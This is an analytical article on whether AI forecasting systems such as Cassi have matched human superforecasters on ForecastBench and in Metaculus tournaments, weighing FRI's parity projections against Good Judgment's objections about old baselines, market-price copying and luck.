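In 2024, Karger and colleagues made the first projections of LLMs matching superforecasters, without giving dates. They extended the trends relating LLMs' accuracy to two other measures: the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers, and the amount of computation used to train it. The trends reached the superforecasters' score at a rating of 1406 and at 6.5 × 10²⁶ training operations.

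Those projections are hard to check because they are for single models. Cassi's system combines several models with its own search process, so it has no rating or training figure of its own.

FRI's later projections used dates. It drew a straight line through the scores of the best LLMs over time and calculated when the line would reach the superforecasters:

| Made in | Overall parity | 95% interval | Dataset questions | Market questions |
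| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | November 2026 | December 2025 – January 2028 | June 2026 | March 2026 |
| January 2026 | November 2026 | January 2026 – November 2027 | June 2026 | August 2026 |
| March 2026 (Brier score) | March 2027 | February 2026 – January 2028 | – | – |
| March 2026 (Brier Index) | May 2027 | April 2026 – May 2028 | – | – |

The projections for the separate question types were close. AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026, a month before the projected date. Cassi passed the superforecasters on market questions at the end of June, between the two dates FRI had given.

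In the first two projections, LLMs reach parity later overall than on either type of question. This is possible because different models can lead on each type, as o3 and GPT-4.5 did in October 2025, whereas a high overall score requires one model to be good at both.

The overall projection is harder to judge because FRI used "parity" in two senses. In the projections, it meant that the AI trend line reached the superforecasters' score. In July, it meant that the difference was not statistically significant, which can happen well before the scores are equal. The superforecasters were still first in mid-July, so that announcement doesn't prove the November 2026 projection was too late. May 2027 does look late, given how close Cassi already was.

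The last two months of the delay, from March to May 2027, came from the switch to the Brier Index. Kučinskas and colleagues don't explain the earlier slip from November 2026 to March 2027, but a small change in the rate of improvement is enough to cause a slip of that size. In January, Bastani and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 0.117 from October 2024 with Grok's 0.102 a year later, an improvement of 0.015. At that rate, closing the remaining gap of 0.017 would take about 14 months from October 2025, until around the end of 2026. If scores improved by 0.012 a year, it would take 17 months, until March 2027.

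The trend could easily shift by that much, because FRI fitted it to only a small number of record-setting models over roughly two years. One new record or a few revised scores can change its slope. The intervals are about two years wide and cover only the uncertainty in fitting a straight line, not the possibility that progress speeds up or slows down.

Even so, the projections were more useful than some expert guesses. The statistician Nate Silver had predicted that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one to two years. FRI compared the two predictions in October 2025 and sided with Cowen. Nine months later, AI systems had nearly closed the gap on FRI's benchmark.

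### What has happened since July 2026?

FRI promised three changes for autumn 2026. The most important is a new superforecaster round, in which people and current AI systems would answer the same questions for the first time since July 2024. FRI also planned to update the dataset questions and add *quantile questions*, which ask for a value instead of a yes/no probability. For example, a question might ask for the figure that the change in Apple's share price over the next week has a 95% chance of staying below.

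No results from these appear to be public as of early December 2026. Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* on 19 November that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. He had spoken to people at FRI, but for ForecastBench he still cited the July announcement.

Metaculus has more recent human forecasts. Its FutureEval tournaments compare a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best AI bots on the same new questions, so they need no adjustment for difficulty. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's score against the professionals, where zero is a tie and a negative number means that the bots did worse:

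| Season | Bot team's score |
| --- | --- |
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was far from significant (two-sided p = 0.935). The people, questions and scoring rule differ from ForecastBench's, so the figures can't be converted into ForecastBench points. But they also show a clear human lead in 2025 that was almost gone by mid-2026, without relying on forecasts from 2024. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot that summer.

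## What does a tie with the superforecasters show?

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, disputed FRI's July 2026 announcement within weeks. Its response, *Not So Fast*, describes the human score as a 2024 snapshot of people "working largely alone, with minimal updating". It also objects to the questions and the use of market prices. Other critics have pointed to the number of AI entries and the comparison of single models with a group.

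### The 2024 panel

The superforecasters worked "largely alone" for only about half of the nine days, because Karger and colleagues made the second half a group stage. Even so, only about eight superforecasters answered each question, while even a basic job at Good Judgment has 16 or more, with a structured method for combining their forecasts and "red teams" that challenge the reasoning. Good Judgment also cites randomized trials in which teams of forecasters consistently beat individuals. Those trials don't show how much better a full team would have done than the 2024 group stage, and nobody seems to have measured that on ForecastBench questions. But the July margins were so small that even a modest improvement could have given the superforecasters a clear lead.

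The lack of updating matters less, because neither superforecasters nor AI systems can revise their forecasts as news arrives. ForecastBench scores the forecast submitted on the due date, so it doesn't measure updating, which superforecasters are good at.

The age of the panel is a more serious problem, as FRI acknowledges. Good Judgment adds that AI developers now know the templates and data sources behind the dataset questions, which it calls an "open-book exercise". Developers can't learn the answers in advance, but they can learn, for example, how often a country's monthly riot count exceeds its average for the past year, and tune their systems accordingly. The superforecasters had no such practice. A new human round would have people and machines answer the same questions, but it wouldn't remove the developers' advantage, so it is important that FRI plans to update the dataset questions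 at the same time.

For the new round, FRI will also have to decide whether the superforecasters may use AI, a question that hardly arose in 2024. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, writes that top human forecasters already use AI for research. If FRI allows this, it will be comparing AI systems with people assisted by AI.

### Copying the market price

When GPT-4.5 led the LLMs in October 2025, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. Bastani and colleagues found that 26 of GPT-4.5's 122 market forecasts copied the price exactly and that the median difference from the price was half a percentage point. Good Judgment complained in July that FRI's new post didn't mention this, and that nobody had checked whether the current leaders were doing the same.

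In August, Dominus calculated what a forecaster would score by copying the price in the prompt. That price has a Brier score about 0.0076 worse than that of the due-date price, which FRI uses to measure difficulty. Adding this difference to the average difficulty of 0.0769 gives 0.0845, which converts to a Brier Index of 70.9.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions, August 2026 |
| --- | --- |
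| FRI's own model runs, without the price (median) | 51.5 |
| FRI's own model runs, with the price (median) | 68.1 |
| Copying the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Copying the due-date price | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

In FRI's own runs, nearly all of the models' score on market questions comes from being given the market price. Models that aren't given the price barely beat a forecaster who always answers 50%, and models that are given it would score better if they copied it unchanged. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 score no higher than a forecaster who copied the market price would.

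Cassi and the superforecasters do score higher, so copying the market price can't explain their results. Even a system that looked up the latest price on the due date would have reached only 72.3. But Cassi's system compares its forecasts with the price, and the superforecasters had prices for all 90 of their market questions. One superforecaster wrote that a price of 36% seemed "about right". The near-tie on market questions therefore shows that the two are about equally good at improving on a price, but not which would do better without one.

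A forecast close to the market price is weak evidence that a model copied it. On half of the market questions, the price is within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, and any competent forecaster will usually end up near it. Exact matches, like GPT-4.5's, are stronger evidence.

#### Does anyone reliably beat the market?

Dominus also tested whether each of 527 entries differed significantly from the market. Of these, 442 did significantly worse, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

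Such a correction is necessary because a test at the 5% level gives a false positive about one time in 20 when there is no real difference. Across hundreds of entries, some will look better than the market by luck. Dominus used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep false positives to 5% of the results counted as significant. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own threshold. With 527 tests, the threshold is 0.05/527, or about 0.0001, for the smallest p-value, twice that for the second smallest, and so on. All results up to the last one that meets its threshold count as significant. Cassi had the smallest p-value for beating the market, 0.004, and the superforecasters had the next smallest, 0.017, but neither was close to its threshold.

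Dominus describes the test as a comparison with the price that entrants were shown, but the calculation uses the due-date price, which is more accurate. Some of the 442 may therefore have beaten the price in their prompt but not the later one.

Dominus argues that the p-values for Cassi and the superforecasters should also be read without the correction, because FRI and Good Judgment had already singled them out. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom FRI recruited for their records in earlier tournaments. It is less convincing for Cassi, which FRI singled out because it was already leading the AI systems, partly on the same results that Dominus then tested. Cassi's p-value therefore probably exaggerates the evidence. The superforecasters' result, however, rests on only 57 resolved market questions.

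Good Judgment prefers a test by the *Financial Times*, which compared an AI system with markets and superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI only matched the market, and its written reasons showed that it relied heavily on market trackers. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Its main example is the September 2025 cut, which they gave a 100% chance while the market was in the low 90s. But if the market was at 92%, their Brier score was only 0.0064 better. The Federal Reserve holds eight scheduled meetings a year, so the test covers only about 14 decisions.

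### Questions that suit machines

Dataset questions make up half of the overall score. They come with long data series and clear base rates, and a machine can process far more data than a person can in the time available. FRI agrees that LLMs may have an advantage on these questions. Good Judgment says nobody would hire superforecasters to predict next month's temperature in a city, because weather models already do that.

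This objection is strong against the preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions, but weaker against Cassi. In July, Cassi was ahead of the superforecasters on market questions but behind them overall, so it must have been behind on dataset questions. Counting only market questions would have put Cassi first.

Good Judgment replies that some market questions are "dataset questions in market clothing". It gives two examples from FRI's post, whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The July question can largely be answered from climate data. The World Cup question depends more on judgment, though past scoring rates help. Two examples can't show how much of Cassi's lead comes from dataset-like questions. FRI could find out by grouping the resolved market questions according to how much relevant data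 existed and scoring each group separately.

The time that questions take to resolve may matter as much as their subject. By August 2026, the superforecasters' market score covered questions resolved at any time in the previous two years, and 33 of their 90 market questions were still open. If Cassi's current entry began forecasting on 10 May, as its name suggests, all of its resolved questions had taken three months or less. Subtracting the market's error corrects for how hard each question was for the market, but not for the possibility that markets are easier to beat over some periods than others. The current evidence for parity on market questions is therefore of little use for judging AI forecasts a year or more ahead.

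### One model against a group

The human score is the median of a group's forecasts, which is usually more accurate than most of the group's members. A model will therefore usually find it harder to match than the score of one superforecaster. GPT-4.5 could have trailed the group median in 2025 and still been more accurate than many of the people in the group.

FRI tried combining models' forecasts from the start. In 2024, Karger and colleagues gave three LLMs each the same three prompts, written by superforecasters, and combined the nine resulting forecasts per question in three ways. None of the combinations made the top ten. Combining forecasts helps little if they share mistakes, which is likely when the models have similar training data.

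The leading systems of 2026 are more comparable to a group, because Cassi's entry, xAI's entry and the system that Alur and colleagues built each combine several forecasts. So the objection applies to many entries on the leaderboard but not to the main evidence for parity.

More forecasts aren't always better, either. Wilson reports that in Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament, a team of the ten best AI bots almost tied with a team of professional forecasters, while a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points per question. The professionals had an advantage because each of them had already passed a demanding selection.

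### Luck among many entries

FRI expected a debate about what it would mean for AI to beat the superforecasters. In February 2026, it published a survey from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI scientists, economists, people from industry and policy research, and superforecasters. The survey asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. The median prediction was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among members of the public.

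FRI called superforecasters the most "bullish" group. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects to that word, because many respondents who expected an early win also doubted that it would mean much, given the old human baseline and the many data-heavy questions. One warned that, with enough evaluations, an AI would eventually beat the mark "by chance". Another thought the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard". Respondents could hold these views and still forecast 2028, because they were predicting a result on a particular benchmark. FRI's July announcement didn't settle the forecast, because the superforecasters were still first overall.

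When many AI systems are compared with the superforecasters, one may score higher by chance. Suppose 20 systems are each less accurate than the superforecasters by one standard error. Each would have about a 16% chance of scoring higher. If their luck were independent, the chance that at least one scored higher would be 97%. In practice the chance is lower, because the systems answer many of the same questions and FRI compares them all with the same human score, so they tend to be lucky or unlucky together.

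Dominus's results on market questions show the same problem. Ninety entries were not clearly worse than the market. If none of them had a real advantage, about two would still appear to beat the market in an uncorrected test, and two did, Cassi and the superforecasters. Given their earlier records, the superforecasters are less likely to have been lucky than the best of hundreds of AI entries.

Luck could easily make AI systems that are slightly worse than the superforecasters appear tied with them. None of the July margins is much above one standard error, and they could look much the same if all four AI entries were truly a little worse. But luck is a poor explanation for why the much larger gap of 2024 disappeared, especially since systems from three separate teams ended up close to the superforecasters. If Cassi was merely lucky, the same version should do worse in future rounds as it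 answers new questions.

### Beyond yes/no questions

ForecastBench tests only probability forecasts for yes-or-no questions. Bastani and colleagues note that this leaves out multiple-choice questions, single estimates of a quantity, and probability distributions over a range of values. Good Judgment says most of its clients need such distributions, along with the reasoning behind them. In trial runs, it also found that AI wrote poor forecasting questions, which relied on data that didn't exist and left it unclear what would count as a yes.

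Yes/no questions don't necessarily favour AI, however. In spring 2026, Metaculus's bot team did better than the professionals on numerical questions and worse on yes/no and multiple-choice questions. Only 27 questions were numerical and nine were multiple-choice, and Wilson (2026) cautions that these samples are small in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*.

Better evidence suggests that AI systems are weak on *conditional* questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won the next election. According to Alexander, FRI tested these around late 2025 and found that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The experts he spoke to thought AI had probably improved since but was still behind top superforecasters. This weakness fits the poor results on combination questions in 2024, because a conditional probability is the chance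 that both the condition and the outcome happen, divided by the chance that the condition happens.

A person deciding on a policy usually wants to know what the policy would cause, which is even harder to predict. If the Democrats win because the economy is already weak, a crash after their victory wouldn't show that they caused it. FRI is studying such questions with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision, and see what happens. They can't do this with real history, though success in the game may not carry over to real policy.

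A tie also doesn't mean that either side is accurate on a given subject. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' famous Millennium Prize Problems that year, and it has since done so.

### A live comparison at Metaculus

Metaculus's tournaments avoid many of the problems with ForecastBench's comparison. Bots and professional forecasters answer the same new questions. The ten professionals, chosen for their records on the site, have three days per question and can discuss it, and the bots submit their forecasts in the last hour and a half. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts, so the bots can't copy them. Each side's forecast is usually its team's median.

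Metaculus also limits the effect of luck when choosing the AI team. It picks the team's ten bots by their results on a separate set of questions. A bot can get onto the team through luck on those questions, but that luck doesn't count towards the team's score against the professionals.

The bots' score on a yes/no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability for it. If the bots give an event 60%, the professionals give it 70%, and it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.6/0.7), or about −15. In April–June 2025, the professionals led by an average of 20 points per question, so the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. In spring 2026, the lead was 1.25 points, so the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 1% less probability.

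The spring result is based on 99 questions, and its 95% interval runs from a professional lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37. The data are therefore compatible with a professional advantage of about 5% in probability. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins when they did better.

Cassi took part that spring, before the date of its current ForecastBench entry. In a ranking of individuals, it came below all ten professionals, though its average of 17.4 points was close to the lowest professional's 18.6. A system near the top of ForecastBench was not clearly better than any of the professionals, let alone a team of them. De Neufville notes that bots took five of the top ten places, including first, in another Metaculus competition in August. He compares such results to exhibition matches, however.

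Good Judgment wrote in July that Metaculus's professionals had led in every quarterly competition "by a large margin". That description no longer fits after the spring analysis, which Metaculus published in September. The professionals' lead was even smaller in summer 2026, at 0.26 points, but the change since spring wasn't significant (p = 0.784), so it doesn't show that the bots are still gaining. The bots' large improvement came between mid-2025 and spring 2026.
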